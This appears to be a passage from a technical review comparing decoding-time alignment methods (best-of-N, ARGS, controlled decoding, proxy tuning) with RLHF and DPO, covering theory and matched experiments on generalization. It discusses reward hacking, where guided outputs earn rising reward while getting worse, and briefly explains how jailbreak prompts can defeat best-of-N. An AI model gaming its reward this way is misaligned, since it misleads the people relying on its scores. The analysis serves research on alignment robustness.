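If a model were a lookup table with a separate entry for every prompt, RLHF on 10,000 prompts could bring those entries to the exact optimum, but the table would still behave like the base model on every other prompt. Decoding with the same reward model would tilt responses toward higher reward on new prompts too. A real network shares its weights across prompts, so training on some of them changes its behaviour on others. Trained-in alignment generalizes entirely through this spillover, which the derivation of π* does not cover. Reward-guided decoding depends instead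 on how well the reward model generalizes. The trained policy and the reward model are usually both neural networks fitted to the same preferences, so there is no general reason to expect either to generalize better.

Decoding-time alignment uses the reward model while generating each response, so the reward model's errors on a new prompt can directly affect the output. Later experiments measure how much the reward model's accuracy falls on unfamiliar prompts. RLHF uses the reward model only during training, so errors that occur only on new prompts don't affect the trained model. But errors on the training prompts do affect its weights, and they can make its responses worse even on new prompts that the reward model would have scored correctly.

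Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model trained on complete responses can fit its training data perfectly and still assign any value to a partial response. In the extreme case, it scores every partial response zero, so the reward doesn't guide generation until the last token. They train the reward model on partial responses instead. The resulting decoder still doesn't sample from a single optimal RLHF policy, because the optimal policy differs slightly with the length of the partial response.

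Even small errors in W can add up. In an example by Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model picks a, b or c with equal probability at each step, and a response is acceptable if it contains no c. The ideal decoder chooses evenly between a and b. Suppose the estimate of W is 10% too high whenever the latest token is a. The decoder then picks a with probability 1.1/2.1 ≈ 0.524. The total variation distance between the actual and ideal distributions (the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event) is about 0.02 after one token, 0.06 after ten and 0.55 after a thousand. The last two figures use a normal approximation.

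This error is harmless, since the text still never contains c. In a second example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the error does reduce reward. The tokens are 0 and 1, the reward is the share of 1s, and the ideal decoder picks 1 about 73% of the time. If the value estimate lags one token behind, it is the same for both candidates for the next token, so the decoder picks 1 only half the time, like the base model. Their remedy is to let the decoder delete tokens at random as well as add them, so that a late signal can still undo an earlier choice. They prove that this prevents the loss from growing with length for a broad class of value errors.

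**Approximation in training.** The equation for J(π) implies that a model that ends training at π instead of π* falls short of J(π*) by β · KL(π ‖ π*). Limited training time, a limited set of prompts and a low-rank update can all contribute to this gap. But if the reward model is wrong, a model that stops short of the optimum may behave better than one that reaches it.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has no reward and so no π* of this kind, but Somerstep, Raman and colleagues (2025) compare it with best-of-N on a toy problem of generating bit strings in *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*. They assume binary rewards, a base model that succeeds on every prompt with at least some fixed probability, and test prompts from the training distribution. When the class of functions being trained contains the target function and the examples are clean, SFT's error grows only with the logarithm of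 the response length. Best-of-N's error can grow in proportion to the length if only the last token counts.

When the model class doesn't contain the target, the ranking can reverse in favor of best-of-N. SFT may earn zero reward however much data it gets, even if some function in the class would earn full reward, while best-of-N still earns some. SFT fails because it weights all tokens equally when only the last one matters, and because it learns to continue correct text but must then continue its own output. Trained-in alignment therefore has its own form of compounding error. Which approach wins can depend on how well the model class fits the task, but this result does not address distribution shift.

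### How far best-of-N can move the base model

If the base model gives a good response with probability p, the chance that at least one of N samples is good is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With N = 16, this probability is 97% for p = 20% but only 15% for p = 1%. Reaching 97% at p = 1% would take about 355 samples.

The ceiling on best-of-N's divergence from the base model follows from a short calculation. Suppose no two responses have equal rewards, and let u be the share of the base model's responses that score below a given response. For a single sample, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N it has density N·u^(N−1), so the divergence from the base model is

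KL = ∫ N·u^(N−1) · log(N·u^(N−1)) du = log N − (N − 1)/N

With best-of-N sampling at N = 16, the model's output distribution can diverge from the base model's by at most about 1.84 nats (units of the natural logarithm), and ties in the reward only reduce the divergence. This ceiling is the same for every prompt, however much correction the prompt needs. RLHF instead penalizes the average divergence over prompts, so the trained model can move far on some prompts and hardly at all on others.

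Token-level guidance avoids this ceiling. If an acceptable response requires twenty particular choices, each of which the base model makes half the time, only about one sample in a million will be acceptable. A decoder with accurate values only has to double the right token's probability at each of the twenty steps. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the gap in computation between sampling whole responses and guiding each token can be exponential in the length of the response. This advantage depends on the scores for unfinished text, which are the least reliable scores available.

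### Over-optimization and the assumptions behind the guarantees

Sampling more responses also turns up more of the reward model's mistakes. Suppose the base model produces a certain kind of bad answer 0.1% of the time, and the reward model ranks it above everything else. Such answers will make up 1.6% of the output at N = 16 and 63% at N = 1,000.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this trade-off for one prompt at a time. They assume that the reward model's mean squared error is ε² on the base model's own responses to that prompt. They measure coverage by

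C = the average of π_good(y|x) / π₀(y|x) over responses from π_good

where π_good is the better model one hopes to match. If π_good returns only the base model's acceptable responses, in their original proportions, C is 1/p, or 20 for p = 5% and 100 for p = 1%. They prove that in the worst case every inference-time method falls short of π_good by at least ¼ · √(C·ε²) in true reward. The fall from 5% to 1% raises this minimum loss by a factor of 2.2.

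Even with the best choice of N, best-of-N has a weaker guarantee than the square-root rate, with a loss of at most about (C·ε²)^(1/3). Leaving out constants and logarithms, C = 20 and ε = 0.01 give a bound of 0.13, compared with 0.04 for the square-root rate, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues reach the better rate by giving each response a weight that rises linearly with its reward above a threshold. In RLHF's optimum the weight rises exponentially, so an overrated response gains much more weight. Training with the same penalty as Huang and colleagues has the same guarantee as their method, so at this level of theory neither approach generalizes better.

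Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute the claim that best-of-N is suboptimal. They measure success by win rate, which is how often a method's response beats the base model's, and the reward model's error by the share of response pairs it ranks wrongly. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, though it still gets worse if N is too large. They prevent this by drawing at random from a fixed top fraction of the samples.

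The two results don't contradict each other, because Huang and colleagues measure average reward while Sriraman and Block measure win rate. A rare but disastrous answer can greatly lower an average reward but hardly affects a win rate, so average reward seems the better measure for safety and win rate a reasonable one for general helpfulness. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) tries to avoid a fixed choice between bold and cautious selection. Its method estimates how heavy the upper tail of the reward scores is on each prompt and adjusts its caution accordingly.

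All three of these analyses take the reward model as given. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, ask when a system can learn to select good responses from labelled examples alone. They assume that

- rewards are binary, and the true reward function belongs to a known class;
- the base model gives a good response with probability at least γ on essentially every prompt;
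- test prompts come from the same distribution as training prompts.

Learning is then possible if and only if the class has a finite "alignment dimension". This is the largest number d of prompts, each paired with two responses, such that every way of choosing the good response in each pair agrees with some function in the class. If d has no limit, the system may learn nothing about the next pair from those it has already seen. At run time, (1/γ) · log(1/δ) samples are enough to include a good response with probability 1 − δ, or about 300 samples for γ = 1% and δ = 5%.

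Distribution shift breaks the second and third assumptions. Huang and colleagues' bounds still apply to an unfamiliar prompt if one uses that prompt's own C and ε, but nobody knows those values in advance.

### Predictions for the four kinds of shift

On new topics, best-of-N should do worst where the base model rarely produces good responses, and adding samples should help only while the reward model still ranks responses correctly. Proxy tuning should fall behind direct tuning where the small model can't interpret the prompt correctly. A constant vector makes the same change to the activations on every topic, so it should generalize best when the desired change is uniform, such as a more formal tone, and worst when it is conditional, such as refusing only dangerous requests.

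Best-of-16 draws sixteen new samples for every reply, so it can keep correcting the base model in later turns of a conversation. But bad earlier replies may lower p, the probability that the base model responds well. A trained model also has to continue from its own bad replies, and we can't tell from theory which approach recovers better.

Value errors compound as the system generates more tokens, so a hundred pages of pasted text before a one-line answer need not compound them. The risk with a long context is that the reward model, the small tuned model or the steering vector was derived from short examples and is less accurate after a hundred pages. The same may be true of a fine-tuned model trained on short examples.

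Jailbreaks can weaken best-of-n sampling by reducing the base model's coverage of safe responses. Against best-of-16 with a perfect reward model, a prompt that makes the base model comply 80% of the time succeeds only 3% of the time, but one that makes it comply 99% of the time succeeds 85% of the time. If the reward model is imperfect, the attacker can also try to mislead it. A trained model has no separate reward model to bypass, and the effects of its safety training may be concentrated in the first few tokens of a response. None of the average-case guarantees covers prompts that an attacker has chosen because they cause errors.

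The theory doesn't establish whether the reward model or the trained network generalizes better from the same preferences. An experiment can test this by giving RLHF and best-of-N the same reward model and comparing the prompts on which each fails. If both fail on the same prompts, and the base model does produce good responses to them, the reward model is the likely cause. If RLHF fails where best-of-N succeeds, the trained network has generalized less well than the reward model it learned from.

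## Matched experiments: reward-guided selection against RLHF and DPO

In an early matched experiment, Kirk and colleagues applied best-of-16 and RLHF to the same starting model, LLaMA 7B from 2023, using the same reward model, and tested both on unfamiliar prompts. Best-of-16 scored higher on one task and RLHF on the other. Later studies compare more elaborate decoding methods with DPO and with PPO (proximal policy optimization, long the usual algorithm for RLHF), but most have weaker controls and test mainly on familiar prompts.

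### Summaries: from Reddit posts to news articles

Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts and their summaries to produce the SFT model. They trained the reward model on about 64,000 pairs of summaries in which a person had marked the better one. For RLHF, they trained the SFT model further with PPO and a KL weight of 0.05. For best-of-16, they sampled from the SFT model without further training. They chose their training settings using only Reddit posts, so news articles had no influence on the fine-tuning.

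GPT-4 compared each summary with a reference summary, and a method's score was the share of comparisons its summaries won. Best-of-16 scored highest on Reddit posts, followed by RLHF and then SFT. The order was the same on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, though all three methods scored lower by similar amounts. Best-of-16 and SFT dropped by the same amount, so selection added as many points on news articles as on Reddit posts.

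The reward model had hardly deteriorated. It matched human preferences on 75.8% of Reddit pairs and 71.6% of news pairs, but people also agreed with one another less often about news summaries (about 66% of the time, against 70% for Reddit). If all pairs were equally hard to judge, those rates of human agreement would limit any reward model to about 82% accuracy on Reddit and 78% on news. The limit is three to four points lower on news and the reward model's accuracy is 4.2 points lower, so noisier labels could explain nearly all of the apparent decline.

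Kirk and colleagues conclude that the whole drop in best-of-16's score came from the SFT model. Selection retains the base model's weakness on new inputs but works well where the reward model transfers. They expect this to favour best-of-N when judging a response is easier than writing one. For example, recognizing toxic text is probably easier than never producing any.

This reading fits the data, but the evidence for it is limited. The accuracy figures come from an existing collection of human comparisons, whereas in best-of-16 the reward model has to rank 16 summaries from a single model, which may be harder to tell apart. Best-of-16 kept its lead over SFT, but that is only indirect evidence that the reward model transferred to this task.

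GPT-4 may also be an unreliable judge. In a check on 25 news articles, it preferred RLHF's summary to the reference 24% of the time (six articles) and SFT's 8% of the time (two articles), while human raters preferred each method's summary 30% of the time. The sample is very small and the check did not include best-of-16, but it gives some reason to doubt small differences in GPT-4's scores on news.

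N = 16 and a KL weight of 0.05 may not be equally strong settings. Best-of-16 was already ahead on Reddit posts, so its lead on news articles doesn't show that it generalizes better than RLHF. The similar drops from Reddit posts to news articles suggest that neither method generalized much better than the other on this task.

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with OPT, an older model family, on three different splits of the Reddit data. At the largest model size, best-of-N again beat RLHF and RLHF again beat SFT, on both familiar and unfamiliar posts. A LLaMA reward model scored the outputs, so the result didn't depend on GPT-4.

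### Instructions with several steps

For instruction following, Kirk and colleagues used SFT, RLHF and reward models from another team's project, AlpacaFarm, all built on LLaMA 7B. The familiar test set consisted of new instructions generated in the same way as the training set. One unfamiliar set, AlpacaEval, gathers instructions from several public datasets. The other, Sequential Instructions, contains multi-step prompts whose steps often build on one another.

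RLHF beat best-of-16 on all three sets, and both beat SFT. On AlpacaEval the three methods had about the same generalization gap, but on the multi-step prompts RLHF's was much smaller. This is the study's clearest result in favour of trained-in alignment. Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage over SFT may grow with the size of the shift, which could explain why RLHF models do so well with real users. They did not investigate why RLHF also overtook best-of-16, and they note that the two tasks differ a lot and that the training procedures were not identical.

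One possible explanation is that best-of-N can only choose among the responses the SFT model samples. If a prompt has five steps and the model completes each of them half the time, 16 samples contain a fully correct response only about 40% of the time. Another is that the reward model ranks multi-step answers badly. Kirk and colleagues report the reward model's accuracy on news summaries but not on multi-step instructions, so both explanations remain open. Length is a third possible explanation, because RLHF models tend to write longer responses and GPT-4 tends to favour longer responses when it judges.

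RLHF also had a drawback in the summarization experiment, where an RLHF model's samples for a single post were much more alike than an SFT model's. A heavier KL penalty, which should keep the model closer to SFT, lowered both performance and diversity. Best-of-N therefore has less to choose from when it is applied to an RLHF model. Kirk and colleagues suggest that an SFT model may be the better starting point for selection.

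### Guided decoding against PPO and DPO

Khanov and colleagues compared ARGS, which adds a reward score to each candidate token, with PPO and DPO. They used the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, and ARGS and PPO shared a 350-million-parameter reward model. The training and test prompts both came from the Stanford Human Preferences data (SHP), which is drawn from Reddit, so the experiment tests only prompts similar to those used in training.

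ARGS had an average reward of 5.98, against 5.88 for PPO and 5.65 for DPO. The reward model that gave these scores also guided ARGS at every token, so the slightly higher score is weak evidence that ARGS's responses were better. GPT-4, a more independent judge, rated ARGS better than or tied with PPO in 72% of comparisons.

The trained models may also have been weak baselines. Khanov and colleagues measured diversity by multiplying together the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that are not repeats. DPO scored 0.096 and PPO 0.247, so their responses must have been highly repetitive. ARGS scored only 0.322 here, but 0.670 with LLaMA-7B on other data. Part of its advantage over PPO and DPO could come from repeating itself less. The LLaMA-7B experiments provide weak evidence for this too. ARGS won or tied 64% of comparisons against greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely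 token and often repeats itself, but only 54% against top-k sampling.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, guide whole segments instead of tokens. Their system ends a segment when the base model becomes uncertain about the next token, which tends to happen where a new unit of meaning begins. The reward model then scores the text so far. If the score reaches a threshold, the system keeps the segment. If it falls short, the system keeps the segment with probability

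exp((score − threshold) / β)

and otherwise discards it and samples another. With their setting of β = 0.7, a segment that scores one point below the threshold survives 24% of the time. The threshold rises as the response grows. Li and colleagues found that ordinary reward models judged these segments more accurately than segments of fixed length, which eases the problem of scoring unfinished text.

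The experiment tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH-RLHF), whose prompts were in-distribution for the reward model. GPT-4 and Claude 3 scored responses from a fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Method | Reward model's score | GPT-4's score | Claude 3's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 5.80 | 5.26 | 6.49 |
| PPO | 6.10 | 5.76 | 6.81 |
| DPO | 6.01 | 5.52 | 6.59 |
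| Best-of-20 | 7.65 | 5.80 | 6.55 |
| ARGS | 7.85 | 5.82 | 6.68 |
| Cascade reward sampling | 8.30 | 6.28 | 7.14 |

Best-of-20 improved on the unguided model six times as much as PPO did when the guiding reward model scored the outputs. The two improvements were nearly equal when GPT-4 scored them, and PPO's was much larger when Claude 3 did. Using only the guiding reward model would therefore have greatly exaggerated the benefit of selection. Cascade reward sampling still beat PPO by about half a point with GPT-4 as judge and a third of a point with Claude 3, and it took a third as long as best-of-20.

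Li and colleagues downloaded public PPO and DPO checkpoints that other people had trained with their own data and settings, so the comparison doesn't hold the reward model fixed. Judging by its name, the PPO checkpoint for their second base model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, was also compressed to 4 bits, which can lower quality. Their results show that cascade reward sampling can beat some available PPO and DPO models, but not that it makes better use of the same preferences.

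The nearest thing to shifted prompts in this study is AlpacaEval and two sets of harmful requests.

- **AlpacaEval.** Every version of LLaMA 7B won less than 2% of comparisons with GPT-4 after an adjustment for length, which is too low to rank the methods. For Mistral, the figures were 6.8% for cascade reward sampling, 6.5% for PPO, 5.9% for the unguided model and 4.8% for DPO. The lead over PPO amounts to three comparisons in every thousand.
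- **AdvBench**, 520 harmful requests. LLaMA 7B complied with at least 93% of them under every method. Mistral complied with 63% under cascade reward sampling, 70% under PPO, 71% without guidance and 76% under DPO.
- **SafeRLHF**, 200 harmful requests. Mistral complied with 82% under both cascade reward sampling and DPO, and with 85% under PPO and without guidance. Best-of-20 and ARGS did worse than no guidance, at 88% and 90%.

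Most of these differences are small, and none of the methods made either model safe. Selection and token guidance did slightly worse on SafeRLHF than using no method, which suggests that a reward model can raise scores for general helpfulness without giving much protection against harmful requests. With 200 prompts, though, a three-point difference is only six responses.

Li and colleagues also replaced the LLaMA experiment's reward model with a smaller one of three billion parameters. GPT-4's score for ARGS fell to 3.49, well below the unguided model's 5.26, and its score for cascade reward sampling fell to 5.48. The swap would not have affected a model already trained with RLHF or DPO. Some of ARGS's drop may be due to tokenization, since Li and colleagues found that ARGS does worse whenever the language model and reward model split text into tokens differently.

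*GenARM* (2024) changes the reward model so that it can score tokens directly. As *PARM* (2025) explains, the reward model is itself a language model π_r, trained on preference pairs, and the reward of a response is the sum of its log-probabilities:

r(x, y) = Σ log π_r(y_t | x, y₁…y_{t−1})

Every partial response then has a score by construction. Putting this reward into the tilted distribution gives a simple rule for the next token:

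p(v) ∝ π₀(v | text) · π_r(v | text)^(1/β)

A single run of the reward model gives probabilities for the whole vocabulary, whereas ARGS needs a separate run for each candidate token. The rule resembles proxy tuning without the division by a small untuned model. It avoids the mismatch between finished and unfinished text, but π_r is still trained on a particular set of prompts, and its token probabilities have to generalize to others.

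### When controlled decoding fails to transfer

Controlled decoding depends on a learned value function, which can fail even when the reward model doesn't. This apparently happened in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Controlled decoding raised the average reward with Qwen3-8B (2025) from 2.76 to 3.09 on HH-RLHF prompts and from 2.95 to 3.10 on SHP prompts, but it did not work with Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024).

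They examined the Llama failure on HH-RLHF. They sampled ten responses to each of 10,000 prompts, scored them with the Skywork reward model, and trained the value function on the results. On 1,000 test prompts, the average reward fell quickly as they increased the guidance strength, even at low strengths. They then rescored the same responses with a different reward model, UltraRM, and retrained the value function. The reward did not collapse, but its best improvement was 0.06, which they regard as noise. The two reward models use different scales, so 0.06 cannot be compared directly with the gains on Qwen. But if the value function were giving useful guidance, the reward would rise steadily with strength, and it did not.

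Doubling the training data didn't help, and neither did other learning rates and architectures, including the one that had worked on Qwen. ARGS did work on Llama with the Skywork reward model, raising the average reward from −0.24 to 1.87 on HH-RLHF, so the reward model contained useful information that the value function did not provide. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that the value function could not generalize because Llama's responses to the training prompts differed substantially from its responses to the test prompts, but they did not test this directly. If they are right, controlled decoding can fail without any deliberate change of topic, since the case study stayed within HH-RLHF.

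A separate experiment on Qwen3-8B kept the reward model fixed and changed the prompts. It trained value functions on SHP and tested them on HH-RLHF and on HarmfulQA, a set of malicious questions that differ greatly from the Reddit posts in SHP. A version of controlled decoding that reshapes the reward during training had the highest average reward on both test sets. This is encouraging for guided decoding, but the same Skywork reward model provided both the training signal and the final score, and the experiment included no RLHF or DPO model trained on the same SHP prompts. Adding one would directly test whether the value function or the trained network transfers better.

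### Reward hacking

Too much guidance can cause over-steering or reward hacking. In over-steering, the text degenerates and even the reward falls, as Khanov and colleagues saw with LLaMA-7B. Reward hacking is harder to notice because the reward keeps rising while the responses get worse.

Wang, Lin and colleagues produced reward hacking with ARGS on Qwen3-8B by raising the reward weight from 0.5 to 2. GPT-4 compared the guided and unguided models' responses to 300 familiar prompts from HH-RLHF. At a weight of 0.5 there was no sign of hacking. At higher weights the average reward went up, but GPT-4 rated the unguided response better more than 60% of the time.

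Reward models often disagree about which response is best. The same team had Qwen3 write ten responses to each of 300 prompts and ranked them with different reward models. UltraRM and the Qwen-based Skywork model put 40% of response pairs in opposite orders and chose the same best response for only 20% of prompts, compared with the 10% expected by chance. UltraRM and the Llama-based Skywork model agreed more, but still chose the same best response for only 36% of prompts. A best-of-10 system would therefore usually return a different response if its developer changed the reward model. Some of this disagreement reflects real differences in people's preferences rather than error.

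Best-of-N is also susceptible to reward hacking on questions with definite answers. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, sampled between 2 and 48 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. As N increased, the reward of the selected response kept rising, while accuracy rose and then fell. Answers with fluent but faulty reasoning can receive very high rewards.

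Even with too many samples, however, selection kept most of its benefit. In the main results, best-of-64 answered 52.5% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with 44.1% for the model on its own. Token-level guidance was less robust. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a weaker reward model, ARGS lowered accuracy from 39.5% to 37.3%, while best-of-64 raised it to 44.2%. One would expect this if reward models score finished answers more reliably than partial ones.

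### Remedies for reward hacking

Capping the reward is the simplest remedy. When Wang, Lin and colleagues capped ARGS's reward at 2 for each token, hacking disappeared even at the higher weights they tested. The average reward was lower than without the cap, but GPT-4 judged the responses better. However, a cap gives every response above it the same reward. In one controlled-decoding experiment, the average reward was 2.95 with no guidance, 3.10 with uncapped guidance and 2.96 with capped guidance, so the cap removed nearly all the gain.

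They therefore looked for the best reward function with values between 0 and B. Under the usual KL penalty, they prove that it is a step function, which gives 0 to responses below a threshold and B to those above it. The threshold for each prompt is the average true reward that the guided model ends up with. Exaggerating the reward can help. For example, suppose the base model gives a worse response 90% of the time and a better one 10% of the time, with true rewards of 1 and 2. At β = 1, tilting by the true rewards raises the probability of the better response to only 23%. With rewards of 0 and 3 instead, it rises to 69%.

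In practice they smooth the step, because a small error near the threshold would otherwise flip a response from the minimum reward to the maximum. GPT-4 rated the resulting responses at least as good as those from ordinary ARGS or controlled decoding in about 67% of comparisons. The ARGS version recalculates the threshold from the candidate tokens at each decoding step, so it can adjust to an unfamiliar prompt. The controlled decoding version sets its thresholds on the training prompts, and its value function has to generalize from there. If the reward model ranks responses wrongly, both versions still follow that ranking, and a sharper reward makes them follow it more strongly.

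Lin and Zhang reduce the number of candidates instead. When the base model is uncertain about the next token, their method chooses one to insert using the gradient of the reward model, which indicates how the reward would change if a token changed. The base model continues from there. After a few attempts, the system keeps the segment with the highest reward and moves on to the next. Because it compares fewer than ten candidates at a time, it is less likely to encounter extreme scores, where the reward model is most often wrong.

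This method's accuracy on MMLU-Pro kept rising with more computation, while its reward levelled off. In the main results, it reached 54.0%, 1.5 points above best-of-64, and took less than a third of the time. Sampling segments from the base model without the gradient gave 52.9%, so much of the improvement over the unguided model came from selecting segment by segment. Unlike best-of-N, however, the inserted tokens can lead the base model towards responses it would rarely have begun by itself.

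Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino adjust how far the system trusts each model. They sample from

p(y) ∝ π₀(y | x)^a · exp(b · r(x, y))

and learn the weights a and b from a small number of prompts for which they can check the answers. If high rewards tend to go with wrong answers, b shrinks and can even become negative. The method extends to several reward models or language models, each with its own weight. They tested it on multiple-choice science questions, with artificial reward models that were wrong at chosen rates, and on school mathematics problems with four language models. They report that calibration made the system more robust to reward hacking while preserving its performance.

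Adding models helps most when they make different mistakes. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino analyse a simplified case in which the models' scores on two-way questions follow a normal distribution. If each model alone is right 84% of the time, four models with independent errors would together be right 98% of the time, but only 90% if their scores had a correlation of 0.5. Reward models trained on overlapping preference data may well have correlated errors, particularly on prompts that none of them has seen.

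Calibration also depends on the checked examples coming from the same distribution as the prompts in use. A reward model that should get a large weight on school mathematics may need a small one on medical questions, and the system would keep using the large weight until someone checked some medical answers. Relearning two weights from a few dozen checked answers would at least take far less work than repeating RLHF.

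## Matched experiments: proxy tuning against direct fine-tuning

Proxy tuning uses a small tuned model for guidance instead of a reward model, so it depends on whether what a small model learns from tuning carries over to a larger one. In the main comparison, Liu and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter (7B) base and chat models from the 2023 Llama 2 family to guide the 13B and 70B base models. They compared the results with the 13B and 70B chat models, which had gone through SFT and RLHF.

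### The Llama 2 comparison

The tests were AlpacaFarm (805 open-ended instructions, with GPT-4 comparing each response to one from an older OpenAI model), GSM (arithmetic word problems), ToxiGen (lists of hateful statements that the model should decline to continue) and TruthfulQA (817 often misleading questions, in open-ended and multiple-choice form). These are the results at 70B:

| Test | 7B chat alone | 70B base | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat | Gap closed |
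|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, wins | 82.5% | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 97% |
| GSM, correct | 23.0% | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% | 53% |
| ToxiGen, toxic responses | 0.0% | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9% | 42.3% | 59.2% | 68.3% | 65% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 81.3% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% | 121% |

The last column shows proxy tuning's improvement over the base model as a share of the chat model's improvement. Liu and colleagues report that proxy tuning closed 91% of the gap on average at 13B and 88% at 70B (87% when calculated from the scores in the table). At 13B, proxy tuning cut toxic responses from 70.4% to 0.1%.

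These averages hide a large shortfall in arithmetic, because the 121% on open-ended TruthfulQA offsets the 53% on GSM. The share of the gap that proxy tuning closed also fell as the large model grew, from 77% at 13B to 53% at 70B on GSM and from 82% to 65% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA.

As a baseline, the 7B chat model alone closes 87% of the gap at 13B and 76% at 70B by the same measure. Most of the headline figure therefore reflects how badly an untuned model answers questions, and the large model itself contributes about 5 points at 13B and 11 at 70B.

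Liu and colleagues also made a more closely matched comparison by tuning Llama 2 at all three sizes on the same training questions. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the proxy-tuned 70B model scored 62.7% and the directly tuned one 63.1%. On GSM, they scored 53.9% and 67.9%. Proxy tuning was weakest on code, where the small tuned model was Code Llama 7B. Given ten attempts at each problem in HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, the proxy-tuned 70B model solved 70.7% and the directly tuned one 89.2%. In three of the four code comparisons, the proxy-tuned model did worse than Code Llama 7B alone.

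### Does leaving the weights alone preserve knowledge?

On open-ended TruthfulQA, proxy-tuned models gave true answers more often than the chat models did (90.5% vs. 87.3% at 13B and 92.3% vs. 85.8% at 70B). Their answers were informative slightly less often, by 1.6 points at 13B and 1.0 point at 70B. Liu and colleagues suggest that decoding-time methods may preserve knowledge better, since updating the weights can overwrite what a model learned in pretraining.

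More cautious answers could also explain the gain in truthfulness, because TruthfulQA counts "I can't comment on that" as true but uninformative. Nearly every response was true, informative or both, so the published percentages can be used to split the gain into uninformative answers and answers that were both true and informative. At 13B, each kind accounts for half of the 3.2-point gain. At 70B, uninformative answers account for only 1.0 of the 6.5 points, so refusals can't explain most of the gain at that size.

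But a cautious answer can also count as informative. Many TruthfulQA questions invite a common misconception, and a model can earn full credit with little knowledge by replying that no scientific evidence supports the misconception. Two other results suggest that this cautious style matters more than knowledge. The 7B chat model gave true and informative answers more often (81.3%) than the 13B and 70B chat models (80.4% and 79.6%), though it presumably stores the least knowledge. Strengthening the small models' offset also raised truthfulness, though it adds no facts.

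On multiple-choice questions, which give no credit for hedging, the chat models scored higher than the proxy-tuned models by 4.2 points at 13B and 9.1 at 70B. This is inconclusive evidence against the knowledge-preservation argument, because proxy tuning adds the small model's preference among the options to the large model's, which could mask knowledge that the large model still has.

In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) tested the same formula on factual accuracy in Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models. On a scale where the small tuned model scored 0 and the large tuned model scored 1, the combination averaged nearly 0.7. If direct tuning had destroyed much knowledge that the combination kept, the combination should have scored at least 1. GPT-4 checked the facts and agreed with crowdworkers on only 61%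 of sampled responses, but when the team closely examined 30 of the disagreements, GPT-4 was right in 77% of them.

Training can damage factual recall. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) found that fine-tuning on facts a model had barely learned made it miss questions it could otherwise answer, while fine-tuning on well-known facts improved its accuracy. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), further training made Llama 2's 7B chat model more accurate without significantly reducing the number of facts it gave. The damage seems to depend more on the training data than on changing the weights as such.

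Proxy tuning can cause such damage too. If tuning makes the small model less likely to produce some fact, the offset makes the large model less likely to produce it as well.

A direct test would start with questions that the untuned large model answers correctly when given a few examples of the format. Researchers would then apply proxy tuning and direct fine-tuning, using the same training data, and count how many of those correct answers each method loses, scoring hedged answers separately. The TriviaQA experiment comes closest to this test because it used the same training data for both methods and required an exact match with the reference answer. Direct fine-tuning scored 3.6 points higher than proxy tuning at 13B and 0.4 points higher at 70B, so there was no sign that proxy tuning preserved more correct answers.

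### When the small model overrides the large one

Suppose a large model assigns 80% probability to the right answer to a chemistry question and 20% to a wrong one. The small untuned model assigns 50% to each, and tuning changes this to 10% for the right answer and 90% for the wrong one. Proxy tuning multiplies the large model's probabilities by the ratios of tuned to untuned probability, 0.2 and 1.8, then rescales them to sum to 100%. This lowers the large model's probability of the right answer to 31%.

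The damage comes only from what tuning changed, so a small model that favoured the wrong answer equally strongly before and after tuning would do no harm. A weak small model can therefore still give useful guidance. Liu and colleagues trained a Llama 2 7B model on recent news and used it to steer GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions about current events. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, even though the small tuned model scored only 37.2% on its own.

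On other tasks, the small model did override the large one. *CPT* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used a tuned 7B model to steer Llama 2 13B on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. Steering lowered the 13B model's accuracy from 53.9% to 50.2%, while direct tuning with LoRA raised it to 66.2%. Across six datasets, the proxy-tuned 13B model averaged 70.6%, the same as the tuned 7B model alone.

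*Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on newer models. The table gives average accuracy over 11 datasets covering text classification, question answering and logical inference.

| Large model (small model) | Untuned | Proxy-tuned | Consistent proxy tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Small model, fully fine-tuned |
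|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B (7B) | 55.9% | 84.9% | 86.4% | 85.8% | 88.6% | 85.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 (7B v0.1) | 77.2% | 81.9% | 86.8% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3 14B (8B) | 84.9% | 84.0% | 91.8% | 89.7% | 92.6% | 90.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B (14B) | 79.3% | 87.5% | 92.8% | 88.3% | 94.1% | 90.8% |

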